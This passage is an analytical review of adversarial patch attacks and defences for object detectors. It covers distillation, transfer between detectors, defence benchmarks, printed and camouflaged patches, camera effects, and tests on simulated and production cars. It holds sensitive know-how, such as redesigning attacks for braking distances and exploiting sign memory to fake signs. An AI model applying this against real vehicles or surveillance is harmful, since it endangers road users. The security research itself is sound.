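Both methods use a teacher to find a stronger patch within a limit. Whether that patch also works better on other detectors depends on how much of the added strength comes from weaknesses that those detectors share. Li and colleagues' recolouring results show both outcomes. With each of the five YOLO surrogates, the recoloured patch lowered the held-out average by 16 to 31 points compared with the directly optimised one. With Faster R-CNN as surrogate, the recoloured patch was also stronger on the surrogate, but the held-out average worsened slightly, from 70.5 to 72.2.

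The unlimited Faster R-CNN patch had transferred poorly, leaving an average of 69.2, so the recoloured version had little transferability to retain. Across all six surrogates, the recoloured patch's held-out average stayed within 6 points of the unlimited patch's. An attacker who wants a transferable student should therefore probably start from a transferable teacher, such as one fitted to several detectors. Li and colleagues suggest the same for recolouring.

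Distillation is less certain to pass on that transfer. Recolouring copies the pattern, including whatever in it affects other detectors, while the feature-difference loss copies only the pattern's effect on one detector. Two patches can produce the same features in YOLOv2 and still affect Faster R-CNN differently. Liu and colleagues match features from the layer just before YOLOv2's predictions, which may add to the problem because that layer comes after the parts of the network that vary most between detectors. Features from an earlier layer might have more in common with those of other detectors that share the backbone.

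Training the same student with two teachers could show whether the student inherits a teacher's ability to transfer or only recovers strength on the surrogate. The teachers would be equally strong on the surrogate, but one would transfer well and the other poorly. If their students transferred equally well, distillation would only be helping the search on the surrogate. If the student of the more transferable teacher did better on held-out detectors, the distillation loss would be passing on something those detectors share.

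## Can distillation make detectors harder to fool, or pass weaknesses on?

Patch-to-patch distillation changes only the patch. A defender can instead use a teacher to retrain the detector to withstand patches. But distillation is also a common way to shrink a detector, and the smaller detector may inherit its teacher's weaknesses along with its accuracy.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed "defensive distillation" for classifiers in 2016. The student learns from soft labels at a high temperature and then runs at temperature 1. If it learns at temperature 100 to give two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their logits must differ by 100 × ln 9, or about 220. At temperature 1, the second class then gets a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient vanishes too. Attacks that follow this gradient fail, so the network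 looks robust. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with an attack that works on the logits, which don't saturate.

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) cites earlier work that found students of ordinarily trained teachers aren't robust, and reports that students of adversarially trained teachers inherit some robustness. But a more robust teacher doesn't reliably produce a more robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), the robustness of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 depended closely on how many of the attacks made on the student also fooled the teacher. When few did, the student tended to overfit.

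### How KDAT works

*KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a robust teacher. The teacher and student start as copies of the same ordinary detector, and the teacher's parameters are frozen. The teacher receives a clean image, while the student receives that image and several versions of it with adversarial patches. The student learns to respond to the patched versions as the teacher responds to the clean one.

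Three of the four losses have roughly the form

$$B\,\big\|h_S(x)-h_T(x)\big\|_p+\frac{A}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\|h_S(x^{\text{adv}}_j)-h_T(x)\big\|_p,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x^{\text{adv}}_j$ is one of its $n$ patched versions, and $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the outputs to be compared. The weights $A$ and $B$ set the balance between patched and clean images. The four losses are:

- **Detection loss.** This is the detector's usual training loss on human labels, calculated separately for clean and patched images. It doesn't involve the teacher.
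- **Feature loss.** This compares processed features, which in DETR are the output of the transformer's encoder. For the patched images, the teacher sees the image with a black square in place of the patch. Otherwise the student would have to guess what the patch hides.
- **Classification loss.** This compares the class probabilities of predictions that overlap, before the detector filters out any boxes.
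- **Architecture loss.** In Faster R-CNN this compares objectness scores, and in DETR the output of the decoder.

The student minimises a weighted sum of all four terms. If the student detects objects in a clean image better than the teacher does, its own outputs on that image replace the teacher's as the target.

### What KDAT gained

On COCO, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues used only 200 images to tune each detector. They trained on DPatch, then tested on it and two unseen attacks: the patch by Brown and colleagues and a standard gradient attack confined to a patch. The table averages their mAP figures, in per cent, over the three attacks. The AD-YOLO defence teaches the detector to recognise "patch" as an extra class.

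| Method | DETR, clean | DETR, patched | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.7 | 33.0 | 49.9 | 20.5 |
| Adversarial training | 55.8 | 42.8 | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| AD-YOLO | 56.4 | 43.5 | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| KDAT | 58.4 | 45.7 | 50.9 | 33.4 |

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues claim gains of 10 to 15 points on patched images and 2 to 4 on clean ones. Their results support the claim for patched images. The claim for clean images holds in five of the six comparisons, but in the sixth, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 51.9 to 50.1.

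KDAT beat AD-YOLO by only 1 to 2 points on patched images. Its larger advantage was on clean images with Faster R-CNN, where AD-YOLO lost about 11 points and KDAT gained 1. The teacher therefore seems to help mainly by preserving the detector's existing performance on clean images.

The ablation is consistent with this. On DETR, removing any one loss lowered clean mAP by 1.1 to 1.4 points but patched mAP by at most 0.5. Patched mAP was 45.2 even without the detection loss, and so without human labels, which is good evidence that a teacher can replace the labels. But every version kept at least two of the losses that use the teacher, so measuring how much robustness the teacher adds would require a comparison with a detector tuned on the same patched images with labels alone.

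On INRIA Person, KDAT raised Faster R-CNN's average mAP from 55.4 to 90.1 on three natural-looking patches not used in training. This was a fairly easy test, because those patches came from the same source as three used in training. The printable patches by Thys and colleagues were less similar to the training patches. On their objectness patch, KDAT raised mAP from 42.7 to 66.5, while PAD, which finds and masks patches before detection, reached 77.0. However, PAD takes about 43 seconds per image, while KDAT adds no time.

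The test with printed patches used Superstore, a set of photographs of retail products with DPatch patches on them. KDAT raised Faster R-CNN's mAP on attacked images from 56.8 to 78.8 and lowered it on clean images from 96.9 to 95.6. The test set has only 30 attacked images, and a third of the test set went to validation.

### Old patches and new ones

For COCO, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues kept only patched images that fooled the undefended detector. This selection favours any detector that behaves differently from the original. Suppose two detectors each fail on half the patched images, independently of each other. On the images that fool the first, the second fails only half the time, so it looks much more robust even though the two are equally vulnerable. Testing a detector tuned for the same time on clean images would show how large this effect is.

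The COCO scores therefore largely measure whether patches selected on the old detector transfer to the new one. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues optimised new patches directly against KDAT, the attacks still succeeded. The average number of optimisation steps rose from 325 to 351 for Faster R-CNN and from 384 to 426 for DETR, increases of 8% and 11%. An attacker with full access needs little extra effort, much as with defensive distillation. KDAT may still be useful against an attacker who has only the original detector.

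KDAT's training procedure may explain this. It makes the patches in advance and doesn't update them as the student changes, so the student can learn to withstand those particular patches without losing the underlying weakness.

### Making new attacks during training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, don't use a teacher. They update the attack as the detector learns:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_p\|_\infty\le\beta,\ \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g),\,y\big)\Big].$$

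The inner maximisation makes the detector do badly on an image $x$ with labels $y$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the detector's parameters $\theta$ to resist the attack. The attack combines a patch $\delta_p$, which may change pixels by up to 64 steps out of 255, with noise $\delta_g$, which may change them by only 4 steps but covers the whole image. The method builds the mask $M$ by picking a random square inside a person's or object's box, dividing it into 64 pieces and keeping the half with the largest gradients. Computing the gradients for the attack and for the detector in the same pass shortens training, which takes 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 for adversarial training with faint noise alone.

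They then attacked each defended detector with full access to it. The table gives AP50 for person detection under AdvPatch and under two patterns that cover whole outfits.

| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Training with faint noise (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

On clean INRIA Person images, PBCAT lowered AP50 only from 96.2 to 95.4.

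In the ablation, training Faster R-CNN with patches alone gave an AP50 of 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below that of the undefended detector. Adding faint noise raised this to 72.8, and choosing the pieces by gradient raised it to 77.6. Faint noise and visible patches therefore seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses, at least in this detector.

The evidence from other detectors is mixed. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP50 under AdvPatch rose from 2.4 without a defence to 23.5 with faint-noise training and 56.3 with PBCAT. On FCOS, faint-noise training lowered AP50 from 53.9 to 29.9, while PBCAT raised it only 4 points, to 58.0. Li, Zhu and colleagues emphasise PBCAT's 28-point lead over faint-noise training on FCOS, but that lead is mostly due to the drop caused by faint-noise training. They didn't train any YOLO models because their method needs an adversarially trained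 backbone, and none was available for YOLO.

### Eleven defences on the same patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences, not including KDAT or PBCAT, using 94 patches made with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Most of these defences find a patch and erase it before the image reaches the detector.

Without a defence, AP50 for people averaged 30.7 and ranged from 4.6 on Deformable DETR to 65.1 on YOLOv7. NutNet, which looks for regions that a model trained on clean images can't reconstruct, raised the average to 76.5. PAD raised it to 76.1, and NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, raised it to 75.9. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly with NAPGuard and by about 3 points with NutNet. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

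Every defence helped less against natural-looking patches, raising AP50 only slightly. NAPGuard raised AP50 by 43 points against T-SEA but by only 3 against patches made with a diffusion model. The diffusion patches were also much weaker, leaving AP50 at 71.2 without a defence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against because they look unlike the patches used to train the defence. In support of this, retraining NAPGuard on more varied patches raised its AP50 on a patch type absent from its training data from 52.2 to 73.2.

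Erasing a patch with black also worked slightly better than erasing it with grey, according to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. This is consistent with what Bayer and colleagues suspect, that mid-grey itself disturbs detectors.

The main comparison uses patches optimised against the detector alone, without the defence. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested several of the same defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. The table compares the two studies' AP50 results for Faster R-CNN.

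| Defence | Fixed patches (Zheng and colleagues) | Adaptive AdvPatch (Li, Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| AD-YOLO | 72.8 | 39.0 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |

The three defences that did best against fixed patches did worst against adaptive ones. LGS, which smooths areas where pixels change abruptly, made the detector perform worse than it did with no defence. The first column averages several attacks and the second covers one, so the drops aren't exact, but the set-up is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

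Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, roughly a measure of visual disorder. Zheng and colleagues argue that Jedi remains effective because a patch that avoids high entropy is also weaker. In their adaptive tests, PAD was the most robust. SAC, which uses a segmentation network, was easy to bypass, so the two studies disagree about SAC.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels. Defences that worked on digital images generally worked on these photographs too, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it tended to misidentify people as patches and erase them.

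### Patches made for other detectors

An attacker often has no access to the defended detector, so results for transferred patches matter at least as much as results for adaptive ones. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark doesn't cover transfer, because they made each patch on the detector they tested it on. The appendix to *PBCAT* reports transfer results. T-SEA patches made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN left that detector with an AP50 of 31.7 and the PBCAT version with 90.9. Natural-looking patches left them with 54.4 and 86.3.

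PBCAT clearly withstands these patches, but the difference overstates its benefit because the first figure in each pair is a white-box result, while the second measures transfer to a detector with different parameters. Another ordinary Faster R-CNN trained separately might also have resisted the patches to some extent.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested how well AdvPatch transfers between three PBCAT-trained detectors, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR. Five of the six transfer results lie between 69.2 and 83.1. The sixth, between FCOS and DN-DETR, is 59.9, close to their white-box scores of 58.0 and 56.3. The table's labels don't make clear which was the target, but either way the two detectors still share a weakness.

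The matrix doesn't include ordinary detectors as targets. *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained classifiers make better surrogates than ordinary ones. If that also holds for detectors, publishing a hardened detector could help people attack undefended ones.

### Does a student inherit its teacher's weaknesses?

If a patch made on a large detector also fools the small detector distilled from it, the student may have inherited the weakness or acquired it independently, from shared training data or a similar architecture. Training the same student without the teacher and testing the patch on it can distinguish these explanations.

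Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) ran this control on ImageNet classifiers in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*. They made small changes to 5,000 images to fool a ResNet-50 teacher, kept the roughly 85% that succeeded, and tested them on several ResNet-18 students. The images fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. Most of the transfer would therefore have happened without distillation, which added 4 to 8 percentage points.

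Repeating the test with a VGG-19 teacher produced the same pattern for both a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 student. The ResNet-18 result matters more here because VGG and ResNet have different designs. However, distillation made no difference when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student was a ResNet-18.

Ojha and colleagues tested whether distilled students are more fragile in general by attacking the VGG-11 students with images made to fool an unrelated ResNet-18. The distilled and independent students were about equally easy to fool, so the weakness the distilled students had picked up was specific to their teacher.

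Ojha and colleagues suggest that matching a teacher's outputs on ordinary images can pass this on because the probabilities reveal how far each image lies from the teacher's decision boundaries. A student that matches those probabilities would then end up with similar boundaries.

Students inherit useful properties in the same way. A teacher trained to ignore changes in colour gave the same answer before and after such a change on 92.5% of images, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without the teacher. A student distilled from the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1%, although it never saw the colour changes in training. Copying features from a middle layer passed on little of this consistency, while copying deeper layers passed on more. Many distilled detectors learn from their teacher's features, so how much they inherit may depend on which layer they copy.

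*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) shows the same thing with a planted fault. A small text model trained to write "tha" instead of "the" passed the error to its students, and the effect was stronger when the teacher's outputs had more weight in their training. Control students made the error less often. However, a planted fault is part of the behaviour the student copies, while a weakness to patches may never show on the training images.

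### From classifiers to detectors

These results make it plausible that distilled detectors inherit some weaknesses from their teachers, but they don't show how much vulnerability to patches would carry over. Detectors already share many weaknesses without distillation. Yan and colleagues attribute transfer between YOLO versions to common architectural features, and shared training data probably adds to it.

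Patches also transfer between classifiers without distillation. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested patches that other researchers had optimised on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 46.5% and ResNet-50's from 82.7% to 60.9%, while a vision transformer lost only about 2 percentage points. They did not test a plain patch for comparison, so covering part of the image may explain some of these drops.

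A measurement on detectors could combine both of Ojha and colleagues' controls. Let $H_{a\to b}$ be the harm that a patch made on detector $a$ does to detector $b$, beyond the harm from a plain patch. With a teacher $T$, its distilled student $D$, the same student trained without a teacher $N$, and an unrelated detector $F$, the inherited part is

$$I=(H_{T\to D}-H_{T\to N})-(H_{F\to D}-H_{F\to N}).$$

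For example, if the teacher's patch lowers the distilled student's mAP by 40 points and the independent student's by 34, the difference is 6 points. If the unrelated detector's patch lowers them by 22 and 20, 2 of those 6 points reflect general fragility and the other 4 reflect inheritance. As in the proposed test of surrogates, both students need the same starting weights and training images.

The practical risk is that attacks transfer from teacher to student. If a company distils a small detector from a large public one, an attacker can download the teacher and use it as the surrogate. The guarantee that Lukyanov and colleagues proved for *Model Mimic Attack* doesn't cover this case, because it concerns attacks that go from student to teacher.

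### Compression without a teacher

Developers also shrink networks by quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, and by pruning, which removes some parameters. Both methods produce a modified copy of the original network, so the copy could keep the original's weaknesses more directly than a distilled student does.

*Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that patches made on 32-bit classifiers stayed effective on quantised versions. One attack succeeded 49.9% of the time on a ResNet-34 with 2-bit parameters. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) compared the patch gradients of a 32-bit model with those of its quantised versions and found a cosine similarity of 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits. Finished attacks transfer better than these low values would lead one to expect, as they also do with ensembles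 of classifiers.

Pruning may disrupt transfer more than quantisation does. In *AERIAL* (September 2026), a study of networks that decode brain signals, 8-bit quantisation largely preserved the transfer of attacks, while removing half the parameters consistently weakened it. Accuracy and resistance to white-box attacks could be nearly the same in both cases, so measuring them would not have revealed the difference. The pruned networks' gradients differed more from the originals' than the quantised networks' did. The study did not cover patch attacks or vision models, but the same comparison would be easy to run on a detector and its compressed versions.

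## Do the results hold for printed patches and whole driving or surveillance systems?

A patch that lowers mAP on a dataset may still not make a car run a stop sign or a surveillance system lose a person. The printer changes the patch's colours, the camera processes the picture, and the pattern looks smaller from farther away. Software then combines detections from many frames before the car or an operator acts on them. Researchers have measured how much most of these steps weaken a patch, but usually with different attacks, so the losses can't simply be multiplied together.

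### Printing

Wu and colleagues' patches worked less well when printed than in simulation. The printed tests by Liu and colleagues and of AdvAD did not report success rates. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size car, a Peugeot 307, in printed film and photographed it with and without the film. Their preprint, *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, has not been peer reviewed. This camouflage covers far more of the object than a patch does, which should help the attacker. The table gives the percentage of cars each detector missed.

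| Detector | Simulation, plain | Simulation, camouflaged | Real car, plain | Real car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 | 59.5 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 | 63.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 percentage points in simulation but only 13 on the real car. It raised RT-DETR's by 50 points in simulation and 2.5 on the real car.

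Printing doesn't explain all of this loss. The researchers had optimised the pattern on a different car model and sized it for a scale model, so they had to stretch and enlarge it to fit the Peugeot. The plain car was also much easier to detect in the photographs than in the simulation.

The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, and SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the camouflaged car slightly less often than the plain one. Differences of around 3 points may therefore come from the light or the camera position, and RT-DETR's increase is no larger than that.

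In the evening, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues suggest that the camera captures less of the fine pattern in low light. But Faster R-CNN missed the plain car 13.6% of the time by day and the camouflaged car only 0.5% of the time in the evening, so the car was probably easier to detect in the evening photographs, with or without camouflage.

### The camera

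A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a picture by adjusting colour and brightness and removing noise. Cameras do this differently, which can affect whether an attack works. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that fool a classifier when images come through one camera's processor or lens, but not when the same classifier is used with other cameras.

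Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, tried to make a patch that works through any camera. They trained a network $f$ to imitate an image processor with six adjustable settings $\Theta$, then solved

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{\Theta}\ L\big(g(I,\,f(P;\Theta)),\,y\big),$$

where $P$ is the patch, $g$ the detector, $I$ the scene and $L$ the detector's error against the true labels $y$. The optimiser alternates between improving the patch and finding the camera settings that weaken it most. DOEPatch uses the same kind of contest to set the weights of its detectors.

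They printed the patches and photographed a person carrying each one with two ordinary cameras and four phones, taking 20 pictures per camera. The table gives attack success rates on YOLOv5, in per cent.

| Patch | Range over six cameras | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 |
| T-SEA | 0–5 | 0.8 |
| AdvPatch | 0–35 | 17.5 |
| New patch, no camera network | 55–85 | 70.0 |
| New patch, random camera settings | 50–80 | 68.3 |
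| New patch, full method | 90–100 | 95.8 |

The full method worked well on every camera, but it kept two thirds of its advantage over AdvPatch without the camera network. Random camera settings didn't help, so the rest of the gain came from searching for the worst settings.

On digital images, T-SEA lowered the detector's average precision more than the new patch did but hid fewer people, which supports Cao and colleagues' warning about mAP. Wei and colleagues count an attack as a failure even if the detector's box covers only half of the person.

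Wu and colleagues blamed compression for part of the effectiveness that patches lose when printed. In this study, compressing the photographs as JPEGs lowered the full method's success rate only from 95.8% to 93.3%, and raised the success rate of the version without the camera network from 70.0% to 90.8%. Compression is evidently not a dependable defence. But all these results are for one detector, which Wei and colleagues also used to make their own patches, so the results show transfer between cameras and not between detectors.

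*DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) tested a printed patch on smart cameras that run a small YOLOv3 on the device. The patch succeeded up to 65% of the time, compared with 82% in digital tests on YOLOv7. Because the detectors differ, the gap doesn't measure how much printing weakens the patch.

### Distance and tracking

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* that earlier patterns commonly lose much of their effect at medium and long distances. One cause is that simulated patterns don't look the way real ones do from far away. This weakness limits attacks on cars, which need to detect pedestrians early enough to brake.

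Most systems also have a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. It starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row, so a single missed frame usually has no effect. Suppose a tracker deletes a track after six misses in a row. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of missing the object in each frame, the chance that it misses the object in any given six consecutive frames is 1.6%. If the chance of a miss is 90% per frame, this rises to 53%.

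Huang and colleagues therefore designed their clothing with a loss that rewards consecutive missed detections. In physical tests, the clothing succeeded 74.8% of the time against YOLOv5 and lowered the average confidence from 84% to 39%. They acknowledge that existing patches affect deployed surveillance systems much less than expected.

### Simulated driving

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether adversarial stop signs make a car break traffic rules. They printed five signs based on earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detector found the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then randomly dropped detections to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and controllers for speed and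 steering.

The attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71%, but the car stopped at the line in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. In one attack on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres away. The car needs about 15 metres to brake at 30 mph, so the system was already tracking the sign when it had to start braking.

The 71% figure is also misleading. It comes from an attack on YOLOv2, which didn't detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. The average miss rate for a clean sign over the same distances was 66%, so the attack added only 5 percentage points.

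Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances where a missed detection affects braking. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had an average success rate of only 62%, but at 35 mph it caused a violation in every run. An attack's average success rate over all distances is therefore a poor predictor of how often it causes violations.

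The original result of no violations also depends on the car's settings. In a separate test at 35 mph with gentle braking, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the tracker deleted the sign after six missed detections, and in 50% when it deleted the sign after five. With harder braking, there were no violations in either case. The simulator may make tracking look more protective than it is, because it drops detections at random. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real misses probably last for more consecutive frames.

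In the pedestrian tests, an adversarial T-shirt from earlier work, added digitally to real videos, already led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. Both the stop-sign and pedestrian tests used attacks designed for the detector in the car, so they don't measure transfer to other detectors.

### Production cars

Carmakers don't publish their detectors, so an attack on a production car usually depends on transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

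The researchers reproduced three attacks that hide signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) and made patches for each with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so the two surrogates gave ten combinations for each attack. The researchers made three drives for each combination.

| Attack | Transfer rate in its original paper (%) | Combinations that worked on the cars |
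|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer never worked, although its paper had reported success on a commercial car. The two successful combinations both involved the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. Wang and colleagues reported the results to the manufacturers.

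The failures are less conclusive than they look, because an attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also estimate that their results apply to a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

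### How cars remember signs

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past its position, even if it was visible for only one second and then disappeared for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work throughout the car's approach, while one that makes the car register a fake sign has to work only once.

Wang and colleagues express this with two formulas. They divide the approach into $n$ equal stretches, in which a hiding attack succeeds at rates $h_i$ and a fake sign at rates $a_i$. The chances of success against the whole system are then

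$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad A=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)},$$

where $d$ is the distance from which the detector can normally see the sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time it takes to memorise a sign. The car therefore has $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise it. With five chances and a rate of 50% at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign 97%.

Across six academic detectors, transferred hiding attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% by the usual measure and 12.6% by the new one. For SIB, which has both hiding and fake-sign versions, transferred fake signs reached 64.2% by the new measure, compared with 12.4% for hiding. Most of the patch research covered so far concerns hiding, which may be the harder attack.

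The formulas assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. If a patch that works at 20 metres usually also works at 15, the product underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed. If a patch always either worked in all five stretches or failed in all five, both kinds of attack would succeed 50% of the time.

Sign memory also doesn't explain which cars the attacks fooled. The vulnerable car had it, and the only car without it resisted all six stop-sign patches. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered more.

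The results also depend on speed, and the researchers drove at only 5 mph for safety. If a sign is visible from 50 metres and the car takes a second to memorise it, the car has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph but fewer than 4 at 30 mph. By the researchers' formula, a patch that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The slow test may therefore have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road.

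### Other sensors and the driver

A printed patch affects only cameras. Lidar and radar measure distance by reflection, so they could still reveal a pedestrian the camera's detector missed. They would help less with a speed-limit sign, because its meaning is in the printed number. A map could supply the limit, but the temporary signs in the production-car tests weren't on any map. Neither those tests nor the simulated-driving study measured how much of a patch's effect remains when a system combines cameras with lidar or radar.

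A human driver may also intervene. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) includes the driver and the car's safety functions in its analysis, and its attack has to cause unsafe acceleration before either reacts. However, the attack changes the camera frames in software while the car is driving, so the results aren't evidence about printed patches.

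### Attackers who can query the target

Transfer matters most to an attacker who can't test the target in advance, because one who can send it images and read the scores can adapt a patch by trial and error.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack that needs no surrogate model. It uses the detector's scores to choose where to put a patch and how to change its pixels, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. The paper counts an attack as successful if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against the transformer-based YOLOS.

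These rates aren't comparable with those for reusable patches, because PatchBandit makes a new patch for each image. An attack also counts as a success if the detector gives the object a different label. The number of queries is unclear, since the paper gives the median for YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. For Faster R-CNN, it lists a confidence drop of 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with a success rule that requires a drop of at least 0.25.

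The printed test covered one patch in four conditions, with bottles about half a metre from the camera. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair or a television in two of them. In the other two it still detected a bottle, once with a confidence of 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place.

Querying a production car is much harder. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 42 drives past a sign took over two hours, or about three minutes each. At that pace, 1,079 queries would take 54 hours. The dashboard also shows only whether the car recognised the sign, so the attacker has no score to guide the next attempt. An attacker who can extract the software, or buy a smart camera that reports scores, wouldn't have these problems.

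### Testing a safety-critical system

Testing a system with patches made on other models takes little effort and doesn't require its parameters. If a patch works and a plain patch doesn't have the same effect, that is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. On the vulnerable production car, two of the six stop-sign patches worked every time and four never did, so a tester who picked one at random would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the weakness. With three different patches, the chance would still have been one in five.

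A transferred patch can also fail because its maker optimised it badly or chose a poor surrogate, and a determined attacker can keep trying. Manufacturers have full access to their own models, so they can run white-box attacks, including ones adapted to any defence. If several such methods fail, that is more reassuring, though still not proof that the model is secure. The tests should cover both fake and hidden signs at normal driving speeds, and record how long each run of misses lasts at the distances where the car has to act.

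Using several detectors can help if they don't fail in the same frames. If a patch makes each of two detectors miss a pedestrian in 40% of frames and the misses are independent, both miss the pedestrian in 16% of frames. If the misses always coincide, the second detector catches nothing that the first one misses. Choosing detectors from different families doesn't guarantee independence, so testers should make patches against each detector, and against both together, and count the frames in which both fail.

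The rule for combining the detectors also involves a trade-off. If the system reacts when either one detects an object, hiding an object becomes harder but faking one becomes easier. If a fake sign fools each detector independently in 20% of frames, at least one detects it in 36%. Requiring both to agree reduces this to 4%, but a patch can then hide a real sign by fooling either detector.

Using different cameras could provide some protection, since the effectiveness of ordinary patches varies so much between them. However, the patch by Wei and colleagues shows that an attacker can remove much of this protection by accounting for camera differences when designing the patch.

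### Urgent or overstated?

Researchers who consider the threat urgent can point to attacks that worked every time on a production car, even though the attackers had never seen its software. Cars of the same model may share that software, so one successful pattern could affect many of them. The simulated-driving study shows that a modest redesign can turn a harmless attack into a dangerous one. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez et al., 2026) concludes that current designs for driving systems built on models that process both images and language also don't protect adequately against patches.

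One reason to think the threat is overstated is that published attacks often fail outside the laboratory. In the production-car tests, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, and Di and colleagues' camouflage lost most of its strength on a real car. An attacker also has simpler options, such as covering or removing a stop sign.

The sceptics are probably right about most existing patches, which their makers optimised for a detector's scores rather than a car's behaviour. But this is a weak reason to expect future attacks to fail, because Wang and colleagues got much stronger results just by changing the optimisation goal. It is still unclear how well such redesigned attacks transfer to production systems, and the 2024 car tests don't answer this because they used only the three older attacks.
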